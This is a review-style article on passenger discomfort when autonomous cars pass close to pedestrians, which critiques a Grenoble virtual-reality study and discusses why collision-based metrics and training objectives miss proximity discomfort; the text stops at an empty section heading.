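# Passenger comfort zones in autonomous vehicles and what collision-based safety metrics leave out

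## Personal space, passenger comfort and learned driving policies

Much of the research on passenger comfort in autonomous vehicles concerns smooth braking, motion sickness and trust. A smaller part studies how close the vehicle comes to people and objects outside it, and how passengers react to that closeness. In a typical case, a driverless car is moving slowly along a street it shares with pedestrians, and a man walking towards it passes the door at arm's length. The car keeps its line and speed, and the passenger flinches even though the car and the man were never on course to touch.

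An autonomous car can pass close enough to something to make a passenger flinch and still do well on the usual measures, because there was no collision, near-collision or jolt. Whether the flinch matters depends on its cause. If it reflects the passenger's rough guess at the risk of a crash, it should fade as cars become safer and passengers get used to them. If closeness itself is unpleasant, a car could be extremely safe and smooth and still be uncomfortable to ride in. Engineers who write driving rules by hand can add a rule about distance when passengers complain. Discomfort is harder to fix in a car that learns to drive through training, because training improves the quantity someone chose to measure and doesn't control the rest.

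### Hall's zones and Hayduk's definition

The idea that closeness can disturb people without endangering them is much older than the driverless car. The anthropologist Hall (1966), in *The Hidden Dimension*, used his own coinage, proxemics, for the study of how people use and defend the space around them. He began with the voice. His colleague George Trager, a linguist, stood still while Hall talked to him from various distances, and whenever both men agreed that the voice had shifted they measured the gap. This gave eight distances. Hall later thought eight too many and settled on four zones, with boundaries at 18 inches, 4 feet and 12 feet. Connolly, Buck and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Navigation on Proxemics in an Immersive Virtual Environment*, give the usual metric versions:

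- Intimate, under 0.45 m. Touch is likely, and people notice each other's warmth and breath.
- Personal, 0.45 to 1.2 m. People can still reach each other, and they talk about personal matters.
- Social, 1.2 to 3.6 m. Colleagues and strangers do business here, and nobody expects to touch.
- Public, beyond 3.6 m. A speaker addresses an audience, and a person under threat has room to get out of the way.

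Arm's length falls in the outer half of the personal zone. Hall described the zone's outer edge as a limit of physical domination, because beyond it one person cannot easily get hold of another.

People quote these numbers far more freely than Hall's evidence justifies. He compiled them by observing and interviewing healthy middle-class adults, mostly natives of the north-eastern seaboard of the United States and many of them in business or the professions. He called the result a first approximation and warned that it did not represent even American behaviour in general. Later findings are mixed. *The anisotropy of personal space* reports that researchers have replicated the ranges across many nationalities. But *Interpersonal Distance in the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis* reports that Hall had only observational case studies, and that controlled experiments have consistently found a smaller personal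 space, with a radius of about one metre. According to *Psychological and physiological evidence for an initial ‘Rough Sketch’ calculation*, averages often fall between 60 and 100 cm, and individuals differ a lot around them.

Hall's zones are also difficult to apply to cars. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* objects that the zones were spaces in which people interacted, not spaces surrounding individuals, and credits the second idea to the psychologist Robert Sommer. This is slightly unfair to Hall, who did write of people inside invisible bubbles with measurable dimensions, but the objection holds for traffic. A pedestrian walking past a car is not in conversation with anyone inside it, so Hall's interviews give no reason to think that 1.2 m is the right clearance (the sideways gap between the car's body and the person it passes).

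The sociologist Leslie Hayduk defined personal space as the area that people actively maintain around themselves and "into which others cannot intrude without arousing discomfort", as quoted in *The anisotropy of personal space*. The definition sets no fixed radius. The boundary is where discomfort begins, so experimenters can look for it with the stop procedure, in which somebody approaches a participant, who says "stop" when the approach becomes uncomfortable. The same definition can be applied to a vehicle, whose comfort zone is the space around it in which an intrusion causes discomfort.

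However, because the definition marks the zone only by discomfort, a "stop" shows where a person became uncomfortable but not why. The person would say "stop" at the same distance whether they feared a crash or disliked the closeness.

### Social space and reaching space

Psychologists and neuroscientists distinguish two senses of personal space. Interpersonal space is the distance people keep from one another for social ease and protection, and it changes with culture, mood and who the other person is. Peripersonal space is the region in which a person can reach, handle or steer around things, and it changes with what the body can do. Tools extend it, so for blind people who regularly walk with a cane, it reaches the cane's full length. A prosthesis has a similar effect for an amputee. *What the study of spinal cord injured patients can tell us* collects these cases.

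Using a tool can extend how far people think they can reach without changing how much distance they want from a stranger. Patané, Iachini and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling Action from Social Space*, asked 24 people to judge how near an unfamiliar man had to be for them to reach him, and how near he could be while they still felt comfortable. The participants then spent 15 minutes pulling in tokens with a 70 cm rake and judged both distances again with a different man. Their reaching distance grew from 59.8 to 63.8 cm. Their comfort distance went from 66.4 to 64.9 cm, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In a second experiment with 48 people, the long rake again increased reaching distance, a 10 cm rake of the same weight did not, and neither rake changed comfort distance.

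So tool use can enlarge the space for acting without changing social space, at least after a quarter of an hour with a rake. Other work makes the distinction less clear. The title of a later study, *Social Context and Tool Use Can Modulate Interpersonal Comfort Space*, reports an effect of tool use on social space that Patané and colleagues did not find. *Body Space in Social Interactions* notes that some researchers also regard peripersonal space as a protective buffer that prompts defensive movements, which gives it part of the protective role that a strict distinction assigns to social space.

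A car could plausibly enlarge either the peripersonal space or the personal space of its occupants. It resembles a very large tool, since it changes how fast they move and what they are about to run into. The nearest vehicle evidence comes from wheelchairs, which Galli, Noel and colleagues (2015) treated as a tool for the whole body in *The wheelchair as a full-body tool extending the peripersonal space*. Unlike a car, however, a wheelchair leaves its user in the open air and moves at roughly walking pace. For personal space, Ferrier-Barbut, Vaufreydaz and colleagues (2018) showed volunteers virtual-reality footage from a remotely driven car in *Personal space of autonomous car's passengers sitting in the driver's seat*, and suggested two possible effects. Passengers may come to treat the bodywork as the edge of themselves, so that a stranger brushing the door feels like a stranger brushing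 their sleeve. They may also feel that they are intruding on other people's space because they are in a heavy machine.

Hall gives a reason to expect the opposite. He wrote that the automobile "seals its occupants in a metal and glass cocoon" and cuts them off from the outside world. If so, a passenger should mind a passing pedestrian less than a person on the pavement would. But Hall was complaining about American freeways and soft suspension, and he measured nothing inside a car, so this is as much a hypothesis as the others.

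The hypotheses make different predictions. If the zone still begins at the passenger's skin, a pedestrian on the far side of the car should cause less discomfort than one beside the passenger's own window. If it begins at the bodywork, which side the pedestrian is on should make no difference.

Patané and colleagues also found that participants who walked up to the stranger stopped, on average, 62 cm away, but when they stood still and the stranger walked up to them, they halted him at 69 cm. People seem to want more room when somebody else is approaching. A passenger in a driverless car never does the approaching and so may want more room too, but this is a guess, because nobody in the experiment sat in a vehicle.

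### What comfort means in automated driving

Researchers on automated driving disagree about what comfort is. Peng, Horn and colleagues (2024) collected definitions from the literature in *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving*. One defines comfort as the absence of uneasiness and distress. Another also requires pleasantness. A third adds confidence that the vehicle is operating in an apparently safe way, which makes a judgement about safety part of comfort itself. Some researchers have also combined these ideas in questionnaires, asking riders for a single rating of how "safe/natural/comfortable" a drive felt, so later analysis cannot separate the three qualities.

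Peng and colleagues held a two-hour online workshop in July 2021 with nine experts who had hands-on experience of automated vehicles. The experts wrote down words for comfortable and uncomfortable rides, first in taxis, buses and trains and then in automated vehicles. The organisers sorted the words for automated vehicles into seven categories of comfort, including ease, perceived safety and pleasantness, and ten of discomfort, including unease, physical discomfort, lack of control and lack of trust in AI. The experts used more words for discomfort, and more intense ones. The results suggested that comfort is a calm and pleasant state, and that removing what is unpleasant is not enough to achieve it.

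That last point is a reasonable working definition, though it rests on the vocabulary of nine specialists, all of whom became co-authors of the paper. Peng and colleagues say their framework still needs empirical testing. Oddly, none of its ten categories of discomfort is closeness to people outside the car. Personal space comes up only once, in a point about crowding by other passengers inside the vehicle.

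Distance enters their framework elsewhere, as a property of the driving. Peng and colleagues divide an automated driving style into the vehicle's kinematics, such as how it accelerates and brakes, and its proxemics, the distance it keeps from other things on or beside the road. They list perceived safety separately, as a psychological factor. Three terms follow from this division:

- Motion discomfort is unease caused by the acceleration, jerk or rotation that the occupant feels, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes.
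- Proximity discomfort is unease caused by how close the vehicle comes to people or objects.
- Perceived risk is a person's own judgement of how dangerous a situation is, as opposed to the measured probability of harm.

Motion discomfort is easy to tell from the other two. A car that brakes hard on an empty road jolts its passenger, while one that passes a pedestrian in a straight line at constant speed causes no jolt, however small the gap.

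Proximity discomfort and perceived risk are much harder to separate, because people judge danger partly by closeness. The passenger who flinches at the man by the door may have briefly thought that the man could stumble. Passengers can perceive risk without closeness, as when a car approaches a distant red light too fast. The dispute is over whether closeness still causes any discomfort once a passenger is convinced that nothing will happen. If it doesn't, a good model of perceived risk would account for both.

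### Policies, objectives and metrics

A driving policy is the part of an automated vehicle that converts a description of the scene (the road, the car's speed, the positions of other road users) into a steering and speed command or a short planned path. A learned driving policy acquires this mapping through training, either on data or by trial and error, and is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training gradually changes the parameters to raise or lower one chosen quantity, called the objective.

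In imitation learning the data are recordings of human driving. Write s for a recorded situation, a for what the human driver did in it, and π(s) for what the policy would do. Training then lowers the average mismatch over all N recorded moments:

(1/N) × Σ (π(s) − a)²

This formula has no term for pedestrians, comfort or collisions. If human drivers habitually leave a metre beside people on foot, the policy will tend to leave about a metre too, because the habit is in the recordings. But a driver may be content with a gap that bothers a passenger. The plain version of the formula also penalises the same error equally everywhere, so a steering mistake that takes half a metre off the gap to a pedestrian counts no more than an identical mistake beside an empty field.

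Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, mostly in simulation. The policy drives, a formula awards a reward r at each time step, and training raises the expected total, often with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

E[ Σ γᵗ × r(t) ]

Designers of a learned driving policy must specify what they want in a reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward gives one point for each metre of progress, subtracts 1,000 points for a collision and subtracts a little for jerk. A car approaching a pedestrian can hold its line and pass at 0.2 m, or move over and pass at 1.2 m, losing half a point through reduced progress and added jerk. Moving over raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than 0.5/1,000, or one in 2,000. If the simulated pedestrians always walk in straight lines, moving over doesn't lower that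 chance, and training will favour the close pass. If they sometimes stumble or turn, the collision penalty will lead the car to leave some clearance. In both cases the reward ignores the passenger's feelings, and any resulting comfort is a by-product of how erratically the simulated pedestrians move.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020) reviews models that predict where pedestrians will walk by inferring such rewards from their observed paths. Applied to drivers, the same method could in principle infer how much they value clearance from how far they go out of their way to keep it.

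An evaluation metric is a number that engineers compute from a policy's driving to judge it. Unlike optimizing an objective, computing a metric doesn't change the policy's parameters. A collision-based metric scores safety from collisions or from closeness to a predicted collision. The same quantity can serve as both objective and metric, but engineers can also train a policy purely to copy human drivers and then judge it by how often it crashes. If they train twenty versions and keep the one with the best score, the metric also helps determine how the chosen policy drives, though more weakly than an objective would.

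If the training objective leaves out a source of discomfort, the metric can still detect it, and someone may then change the training. If the metric leaves it out too, it will show up only in what passengers say. Time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction, misses the discomfort in the example of the man at the car door. He and the car are moving along parallel lines, so TTC has no value whether the gap between them is 1.2 m or 0.2 m.

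## The virtual-reality study of passengers' personal space

In Grenoble, Ferrier-Barbut and colleagues filmed pedestrians walking past a car on a parallel path. They showed the films to 19 people in virtual-reality headsets and asked them to say when a pass made them uncomfortable. Few experiments have tested a car passenger's comfort zone this directly, but this one is small and its published tables contain mistakes.

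The idea behind the study goes back to at least 1987. According to *Probabilistic representation of driver space and its inference from trajectory data*, Marsh and Collett proposed that year that drivers extend their personal space beyond the vehicle. In 2011 Hennessy, Howard and Carr named this "driver space" and measured it by showing people a picture of a car from above and asking them to imagine a driving situation and draw a box around the car. Nils Lubbe and co-workers instead had people drive, in two experiments with 108 and 62 volunteers. A pedestrian unexpectedly crossed in front of the car, and the researchers took measurements when the driver braked.

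Braking shows where drivers start to avoid a collision. Ferrier-Barbut and colleagues wanted to know whether people still have a comfort zone when they are not driving and there is no collision to avoid. They therefore gave participants no controls and had the pedestrian walk alongside the car's path, never across it.

### The recordings and the task

The car was a Renault Zoe, a small electric hatchback 1.73 m wide, which the laboratory had fitted with laser scanners and other equipment for automated driving. During filming, however, someone outside the car and out of the camera's view drove it by remote control, while the on-board computer capped the speed. A 360° camera hung from the ceiling at a driver's eye level. The researchers put a soft, clothed dummy in the driver's seat below it, so that viewers who looked down would see a stomach and legs. No hands held the steering wheel, which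 sometimes turned a little as the car corrected its path.

Each scene began with the pedestrian 30 m ahead. He walked towards the car in a straight line at constant speed, looking in front of him and not into the car, and passed it on one side. The scenes differed in four ways:

- Clearance: 0.2, 1.2 or 3.6 m, measured from the car's wings. The two larger values match the outer edges of Hall's personal and social zones.
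- Speed of the car: 0, 7.5 or 15 km/h.
- Side: left or right. The car was left-hand drive, so the viewer sat on the left.
- Number of pedestrians: one, or three walking abreast. For a group, the clearance is that of the nearest person.

The combinations make 36 scenes. The six with three pedestrians at 1.2 m served only to get participants used to the headset. Participants then watched the other 30 in one of three shuffled orders, which gave 570 scored responses.

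The volunteers were 15 men and 4 women, all staff or master's students at the researchers' centre, and all with driving licences. Because the headset's tracking system does not work inside a vehicle, they sat in a quiet room, on a chair without armrests. They were told to say "stop" when the pedestrian was so close to the car that they felt uncomfortable. An experimenter wrote down a 1 for each scene in which a volunteer said "stop" and a 0 for each scene in which they didn't.

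The Grenoble experiment used a loose version of the stop procedure. In the usual version, which *Social Context and Tool Use Can Modulate Interpersonal Comfort Space* describes, the participant halts an approach and the remaining gap is the measurement. In Grenoble, the film fixed the clearance beforehand, so saying "stop" amounted to reporting that the clearance was uncomfortable. The experiment therefore shows how often people objected to each of three clearances, but not where any one person's boundary lies.

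### How often participants said "stop"

Ferrier-Barbut and colleagues published percentages, and the counts below follow from them.

| Car | 0.2 m | 1.2 m | 3.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 9 of 76 (11.8%) | 1 of 38 (2.6%) | 0 of 76 |
| 7.5 km/h | 52 of 76 (68.4%) | 5 of 38 (13.2%) | 1 of 76 (1.3%) |
| 15 km/h | 50 of 76 (65.8%) | 2 of 38 (5.3%) | 1 of 76 (1.3%) |
| All speeds | 111 of 228 (48.7%) | 8 of 114 (7.0%) | 2 of 228 (0.9%) |

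Most of the discomfort came from a moving car passing a pedestrian at 0.2 m, which accounted for 102 of the 121 stops. There were few stops at 1.2 m and almost none at 3.6 m. Clearance and the car's speed both had statistically significant effects, but for speed the significant difference was between a parked car and a moving one, not between 7.5 and 15 km/h.

The researchers had also expected more stops when the pedestrian passed on the viewer's own side and when there were three pedestrians instead of one. Neither factor had a significant effect.

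The paper describes these figures as percentages of subjects, but they are percentages of responses. Each of the 19 participants watched the moving car pass someone at 0.2 m eight times, and there is no published breakdown by person. Participants said "stop" on 102 of the 152 passes, so at least 13 of them must have said it at least once, and the result does not come from a few nervous people. They said nothing on the other 50, so at least seven participants let at least one pass go by without objecting.

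The significance tests are harder to judge. The researchers used Cochran's Q, which checks whether the rate of yes answers differs between conditions that the same people went through, and a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes. They don't mention a term in the regression for the individual participant. Without one, the regression would treat 570 answers from 19 people as if they came from 570 people, making the results look more certain than they are. The main contrasts are big enough to remain significant with such a term, but the smaller ones may not be.

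### Mistakes in the published tables

The worst mistake is in the table that should give the stop rate for one and three pedestrians at 0.2 m and 3.6 m. Its four numbers also appear in the table of results by side and speed. If they were correct, a lone pedestrian 3.6 m away would have drawn a "stop" 35.8% of the time, but the rate for all scenes at that clearance was under 1%. Somebody evidently pasted in the wrong figures, and the right ones are missing from the paper.

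The published comparison between one pedestrian and three isn't fair. The rates are nearly identical, at 21.35% for one pedestrian and 21.05% for three. (The paper's text gives 22.5% for three, which doesn't match any table.) But the rate for one pedestrian includes all 114 responses at 1.2 m, where people seldom objected, while the rate for three includes none at that distance, because the researchers had used those scenes for practice. Without the responses at 1.2 m, there were 65 stops in 228 responses for one pedestrian (28.5%) and 48 in 228 for three (21.1%).

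So a lone pedestrian may have bothered people more than a group did, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. A simple test that treats the answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.07 for this difference, just short of significance. This is weak evidence, since the test uses only the published percentages. The researchers' regression included clearance as a factor and may have properly corrected for the imbalance. Still, the data don't justify concluding that the number of pedestrians makes no difference. It would also be unsurprising if two extra people had little effect, since they walked on the far side of the nearest one.

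The other errors are small. The text gives 19.3% for pedestrians on the left and 23.2% for those on the right, while the main table reverses the two figures. Two tables mislabel the middle clearance as 1.3 m. The number of stops on each side also varies with the table used, with 66 on the left and 55 on the right in one, 64 and 57 in another, and 63 and 58 in a third. Each pair adds up to 121, so a few responses were probably assigned to the wrong side. These errors don't affect the results by clearance and speed, which agree in every table where they can be checked.

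### Skin or bodywork

Ferrier-Barbut and colleagues filmed passes on both sides of the car to test whether a passenger's comfort zone begins at the skin or at the bodywork. At 0.2 m, participants said "stop" in 60 of 114 responses on the left, where they were sitting, and 51 of 114 on the right. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the passenger's personal space extends to the body of the car.

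A test on 19 people can easily miss a real difference, though. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 5 percentage points more discomfort on the right to about 21 points more on the left, which is consistent with a sizeable effect of the kind the researchers had predicted. The 15 men said "stop" more often on their own side, 49 times against 34, while the four women said it slightly more often on the other side.

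The same tables contain better evidence for a zone that follows the outline of the car. Such a zone fits the stop rates easily, whereas one centred on the passenger's body is hard to fit to them. If the driver sits about 35 cm left of the car's centre line, as is typical in a small car, a pedestrian passing 0.2 m from the car on the right is about 1.4 m from the middle of the driver's body. One passing 1.2 m from the car on the left is about 1.7 m away. The two pedestrians are nearly the same distance from the driver, yet the stop rates were 44.7% and 7.0%. Moving the pedestrian from the left side to the right at 0.2 m doubles his distance from the driver but lowers the rate by only 8 points.

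The bodywork result doesn't show that this zone is personal space. A passenger who was only worried about hitting someone would also judge the gap from the side of the car, because that is the part that would make contact.

Ferrier-Barbut and colleagues also suggest that passengers take the car into their body schema, the brain's working model of where the body is. Their data don't establish this. The body schema is tied to reaching and acting, and the rake experiment by Patané and colleagues, which the paper cites, showed that reaching distance can change while comfort distance stays the same. If the two are independent, measuring discomfort provides little evidence about the body schema. Testing the idea would require a method like that of Galli and colleagues, who measured peripersonal space before and after people used a wheelchair, both when they propelled it themselves and when they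 rode passively.

### Intruding or being intruded upon

The stop rate was 11.8% when the car was parked, against 67.1% for the two moving speeds together. If passengers disliked having a stranger inside their space, the parked car should have been at least as bad, because at 0.2 m the pedestrian was just as close to it as to a moving car and was beside it for longer. At an ordinary walking pace of 5 km/h (the paper doesn't give his speed), he would take almost 3 seconds to pass a parked Zoe, and a little over 1 second to pass one coming towards him at 7.5 km/h.

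Ferrier-Barbut and colleagues conclude that passengers in a moving car feel discomfort mostly because they are entering the pedestrian's space, not because they are defending their own. In their account, passengers feel protected by the bodywork when the car is parked, but become aware that they are the intruder when it moves.

The first half of the argument is well supported, because intrusion can't be the main cause of the discomfort if the discomfort mostly disappears when the car is parked. But the researchers overstate how completely it disappears. Their finding that clearance had no significant effect when the car was parked comes from testing the left and right sides separately, which halves the number of responses in each test. With both sides combined, the parked scenes had 9 stops in 76 responses at 0.2 m and none in 76 at 3.6 m. If the nine stops came from nine different people,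 a sign test gives p = 0.004, which is fairly strong evidence that closeness still bothered some of them. But each person saw four such scenes, so the stops could have come from as few as three people, which would give p = 0.25 and little evidence of an effect. Only the raw data would show how many people the stops came from, though some passengers may well dislike a stranger passing close to their parked car.

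The second half, that passengers worry about intruding, is a guess about motive, and nobody asked the participants about their motives. The researchers also describe the worry inconsistently, first as awareness of being in the pedestrian's personal zone, then as a wish to protect the car "from hurting others and from being damaged". Both kinds of harm require contact, so a passenger with those worries is thinking about a collision, however unlikely, and that is perceived risk. A parked car can't run anyone over, so perceived risk explains the parked-car result as well as social intrusion does.

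Evidence on passengers' concern for pedestrians is indirect. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, surveyed 116 people about sketches of a driverless golf cart in a shopping mall or airport, and 59 of them imagined being passengers. When the cart was stuck behind a pedestrian with no room on either side, the passengers strongly preferred it to stay behind him. Their most common reason was that this was the safest option (22 mentions). Other reasons included that the cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way (11), that waiting bothers no one (6), and that pedestrians have priority (3).

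Some of those answers sound like reluctance to impose on others, but "safest", the most frequent answer, could mean safest for anybody. The passengers were also not especially deferential. When the cart met or caught up with a single pedestrian and had room to pass, they rated passing on the right as much safer than waiting for the pedestrian to clear the path.

A third explanation is that passengers object when the car doesn't give way to people. The Grenoble car never slowed down or moved over for anyone. Passengers in a parked car don't have this objection, since nobody expects a parked car to get out of the way. In 2022 Isono, Yoshitake and Shino, in *Passenger's Comfort Recognition during Autonomous Navigation of Personal Mobility Vehicles*, found signs of this with ten men in their twenties. The men sat on a stationary mobility scooter, wore a headset, and watched 16 simulated rides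 through a mall aisle with 30 people walking towards them. They used a lever to show how uncomfortable they were from moment to moment.

Isono and colleagues found 46 stretches in which at least two men were uncomfortable, and in 41 of them a pedestrian was inside the passenger's personal space. This overlap is unsurprising, because they defined the space as an oval reaching 5.6 m ahead, and in a 6 m aisle full of people somebody will often be inside it. A more useful finding was that in stretches that were worse than the degree of intrusion could explain, the scooter typically had room to avoid the pedestrian but didn't. Two cut-offs, 3.35 seconds without any avoiding action and 0.7 seconds of not taking a clear chance to avoid, identified six of the seven worst stretches, with one false alarm. The researchers chose the cut-offs to fit those same stretches, so the accuracy would probably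 drop on new data.

If this was happening in Grenoble, the same 0.2 m gap might bother passengers less in a passage too narrow to allow a wider one. The Grenoble scenes can't test this, because the car behaved the same way in all of them.

### Was there really no risk of collision?

Ferrier-Barbut and colleagues state that none of their scenes involved a risk of collision, which they deliberately avoided because they wanted to measure discomfort, not fear. This is reasonable from their position, since they controlled the car, had told the pedestrian to walk straight, and had finished filming without anyone being hurt before participants put on the headset.

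The paper doesn't mention anyone telling participants that the pedestrian and the car would each keep to their line. Participants saw a man approaching from 30 m away, and at that distance a gap of 0.2 m takes up less than half a degree of the view. They could not have known until quite late that he would miss the car. The door mirror sticks out beyond the wing and narrows the gap further, and people sway and swing their arms as they walk. The steering wheel was also making small movements with nobody holding it, which may have unsettled participants. On a real street, a passenger who thought that passing someone at 0.2 m could go wrong would be right.

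The recorded paths therefore had "no risk of collision", but nobody established that participants believed this. The abstract describes the comfort zone as "not correlated to the risk of a collision", but the experiment couldn't have measured such a correlation, because the actual risk was zero in every scene and participants did not rate the risk they perceived. It did show that people object to some passes in which the two paths never meet, so TTC misses something passengers care about. It doesn't show whether they object to closeness itself or to a sense of danger that TTC fails to capture.

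Results were similar at 7.5 and 15 km/h, with five fewer stops at the higher speed. This may not count against perceived risk, even though a passenger thinking about harm should mind a faster car more. The researchers suspected that viewers could hardly tell the two speeds apart on video. Viewers also had less time at the higher speed to decide that something was wrong and say so, because a car at 15 km/h and a pedestrian at walking pace close a 30 m gap in 5 to 6 seconds.

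The responses already collected could help show whether participants' discomfort came from an estimate of risk or from a dislike of closeness itself. Each participant watched 36 passes, including the practice ones, without any contact, so discomfort based on risk should have faded by the end of the session, while a dislike of closeness should not have. The researchers recorded every answer and showed the scenes in three different orders, so they could check whether the rate of "stop" answers fell over the session, but they don't report doing so.

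### Other limits

Even if one accepts that the comfort zone exists, its size is nearly unknown. With the car moving, participants objected to 67% of passes at 0.2 m and 9% at 1.2 m. Objections could drop sharply at 0.3 m or stay frequent until 1.1 m, and either pattern would fit those two points equally well but lead an engineer to choose a very different clearance. The researchers propose studying the range between 0.2 and 1.2 m next. Many real passes on a shared street would fall within that range.

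The instructions also drew participants' attention to closeness. People asked to say "stop" when closeness is uncomfortable may report mild unease that they would not notice on a real journey while using a phone. This probably raised the overall number of stops. It explains the differences between conditions less well, since participants had the same instructions for the parked car and mostly kept quiet. The 67% rate is therefore best read as how often people say "stop" when asked to report discomfort, and the share of passengers who would complain unprompted could be far lower.

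Participants also felt no motion. This matters less for a car going straight at a constant speed than it would in a study of braking, but they still didn't experience the vibration or the sense of being carried along. How well a headset can substitute for a real ride is a question for the wider literature on such experiments.

The sample doesn't support conclusions about groups of people. The women said "stop" in 31.7% of responses and the men in 18.4%, and at 0.2 m the figures were 70.8% and 42.8%. Ferrier-Barbut and colleagues rightly describe these differences as trends that need confirming, since only four participants were women. Women gave four of the eight "stop" responses at 1.2 m, and one woman could have given all four. The participants' background may also matter, because people who work or study at a robotics laboratory might trust a driverless car more than the public does, or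 might know more about how such cars fail.

The study's most important limit for driving policies is that no policy drove the car. A person with a remote control kept it on a straight line at a set speed. The results concern how a viewer feels about a clearance and a speed, so they would apply to a learned driving policy only to the extent that passengers respond to those two things and not to whatever produced them. A trained policy might slow down, drift a little, hesitate or abandon a maneuver, and passengers might react to any of that. The experiment also included no comparison with a human at the wheel, so it can't show that being driven by a machine made the close passes any worse.

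### Later work in Grenoble and Nantes

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, although Ferrier-Barbut and colleagues invited other teams to reuse their recordings with new participants. The closest follow-up came from HIANIC, a French project coordinated by Anne Spalanzani, a co-author of the 2018 paper, at Inria in Grenoble. The French national research agency (ANR) funded it with about €905,000 over three years. ANR's *Human Inspired Autonomous Navigation In Crowds* describes a plan for the vehicle to infer its passengers' reactions and drive in a way that made them comfortable.

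Within that project, Petit, Charron and Mars put 27 people in a driving simulator for *A pilot study on the dynamics of online risk assessment* (2020). Participants rated the risk as the simulated car steered around pedestrians. Their ratings depended on the time to collision when the car began to steer away and on the lateral distance it left. In a further simulator experiment, *Subjective risk and associated electrodermal activity of a self-driving car passenger*, pedestrians crossed the car's path. Participants felt more at risk when the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian was 1.5 m rather than 2.5 m, and when the pedestrian crossed in front of the car rather than behind it.

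Both experiments support the finding that clearance matters to passengers. The second also suggests that no single radius suits every situation, because participants noticed the difference between 1.5 and 2.5 m when someone was crossing, while viewers of the 2018 films rarely objected to 1.2 m when the pedestrian was walking alongside. But the Nantes participants were judging the risk of a collision, whereas the 2018 participants were reporting discomfort in scenes meant to contain no such risk. The Nantes results therefore can't confirm the claim that discomfort remains when risk is absent.

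The Grenoble group shifted its focus to people outside the car. In a workshop talk, Spalanzani (2022) listed behaviour that passengers accept among the group's goals, but the work she presented was about predicting pedestrians and steering through crowds. Personal space was a property of the simulated pedestrians, and one controller kept the car near its planned route while preserving the pedestrians' comfort. In *How To Evaluate the Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles Around Pedestrians?*, Kabtoul, Predhumeau and colleagues (2024), including Spalanzani, proposed metrics for the safety of the car's motion, the quality of its trajectory and the comfort of nearby pedestrians. Trajectory quality may include how smooth the ride is, but a passenger's unease at a close pass is not one of the three categories.

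If the group's 2018 interpretation is correct, this omission matters less than it seems to. Passengers who are uncomfortable because they are intruding on a pedestrian should feel better in a car that gives pedestrians enough room, so a metric for pedestrian comfort would also cover much of what bothers passengers. It would work less well if passengers and pedestrians want the car to leave different gaps. A passenger might want a wider gap because, unlike the pedestrian, he cannot step aside and does not know whether the pedestrian is about to.

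## Other measurements of passenger discomfort

A spoken "stop" gives a yes-or-no answer for each pass, but doesn't show how strong the discomfort was or when it began. Other researchers have timed when drivers brake, asked for ratings, given passengers a lever to press, and recorded sweat, pupils and facial expressions. Most of them wanted to decide when to give collision warnings or to study perceived risk, and few had a vehicle pass close to a pedestrian, so their results are only indirect evidence about the passenger's comfort zone.

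### When drivers brake

Systems that warn the driver or brake for a pedestrian prevent more injuries the earlier they act, but if they act while the driver still feels comfortable, the driver gets annoyed and may switch them off. In *Pedestrian crossing situations*, Lübbe and Rosén (2014) therefore looked for the point at which attentive drivers stop feeling comfortable, using the moment the drivers touched the brake as the sign. On a test track, 62 people approached a crossroads at 30 or 50 km/h while a dummy pedestrian came out from behind an obstruction and moved towards the car's path.

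The median driver braked at a TTC of 3.2 seconds, with a range from 4.3 to 2.1 seconds. The car's speed did not affect this time, so drivers braked at a greater distance when going faster. A TTC of 3.2 seconds is about 27 m at 30 km/h and 44 m at 50 km/h. By 2.5 seconds, 90% of the drivers had braked, and Lübbe and Rosén suggest that a system could intervene at that point without irritating many people.

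Lübbe and Davidsson (2015), in *Drivers’ comfort boundaries in pedestrian crossings*, ran a similar test with 108 drivers at 30 km/h in Toyota's simulator and varied how fast the pedestrian walked. When he walked at 1 m/s, 90% of drivers had braked by 2.6 seconds before a potential collision, compared with 2.2 seconds when he walked at 2 m/s. If he was on course to meet the car, he was then 2.6 m from the meeting point at the slower speed and 4.4 m at the faster one. Drivers braked later for the fast walker even though he was further away, so neither a fixed time nor a fixed distance quite describes their boundary. Part of the difference may be reaction time, if drivers had less warning of the fast walker.

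Braking shows when a driver decided to act, which may be some time after the discomfort began. Drivers often ease off the accelerator before they touch the brake, and they can't react to a dummy they haven't seen. They may also brake out of habit or courtesy without feeling uncomfortable. Passengers in an automated car have no brake to press, so this measure can't capture their discomfort directly.

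Even with a pedal, braking would be a poor measure of discomfort when a car passes a pedestrian walking alongside its path. Slowing down for a pedestrian who is crossing the road gives him time to get past the point where his path meets the car's. In a parallel pass, the paths don't meet. Braking makes the pass last longer without changing the clearance, so a driver who dislikes the gap has to steer. A boundary of 2.5 seconds therefore can't be converted into a clearance.

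Rasch, Panero and colleagues (2020) measured the clearance that drivers leave when they do steer around a pedestrian, in *How do drivers overtake pedestrians?* They analysed 77 overtakings in France by 23 drivers whose cars carried cameras and other sensors, and 297 on a straight Swedish road where a pedestrian walked with a laser scanner strapped to the hip. Depending on the situation, the average clearance was between 0.9 and 1.8 m in France and between 1.3 and 2.0 m in Sweden. Clearance was largely unrelated to the car's speed.

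In the Swedish data, drivers left pedestrians about 0.3 m less clearance when a car was coming the other way, and about 0.3 m less when the pedestrian was walking towards them rather than away. The French sample was too small to confirm either effect. If drivers minded closeness for its own sake, passing someone face to face should bother them at least as much as passing from behind. Rasch and colleagues suggest that drivers considered it safer to pass a pedestrian who could see them and so accepted a narrower gap, which would mean that clearance depended on perceived risk.

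The clearance drivers leave may also differ from the one they would prefer. When the Swedish pedestrian walked half a metre nearer the lane, the median clearance shrank by a third of a metre, so drivers made up only about a third of the difference. They mostly kept to their line and accepted the resulting gap, though their passengers may have been less content with it.

### Ratings after the event

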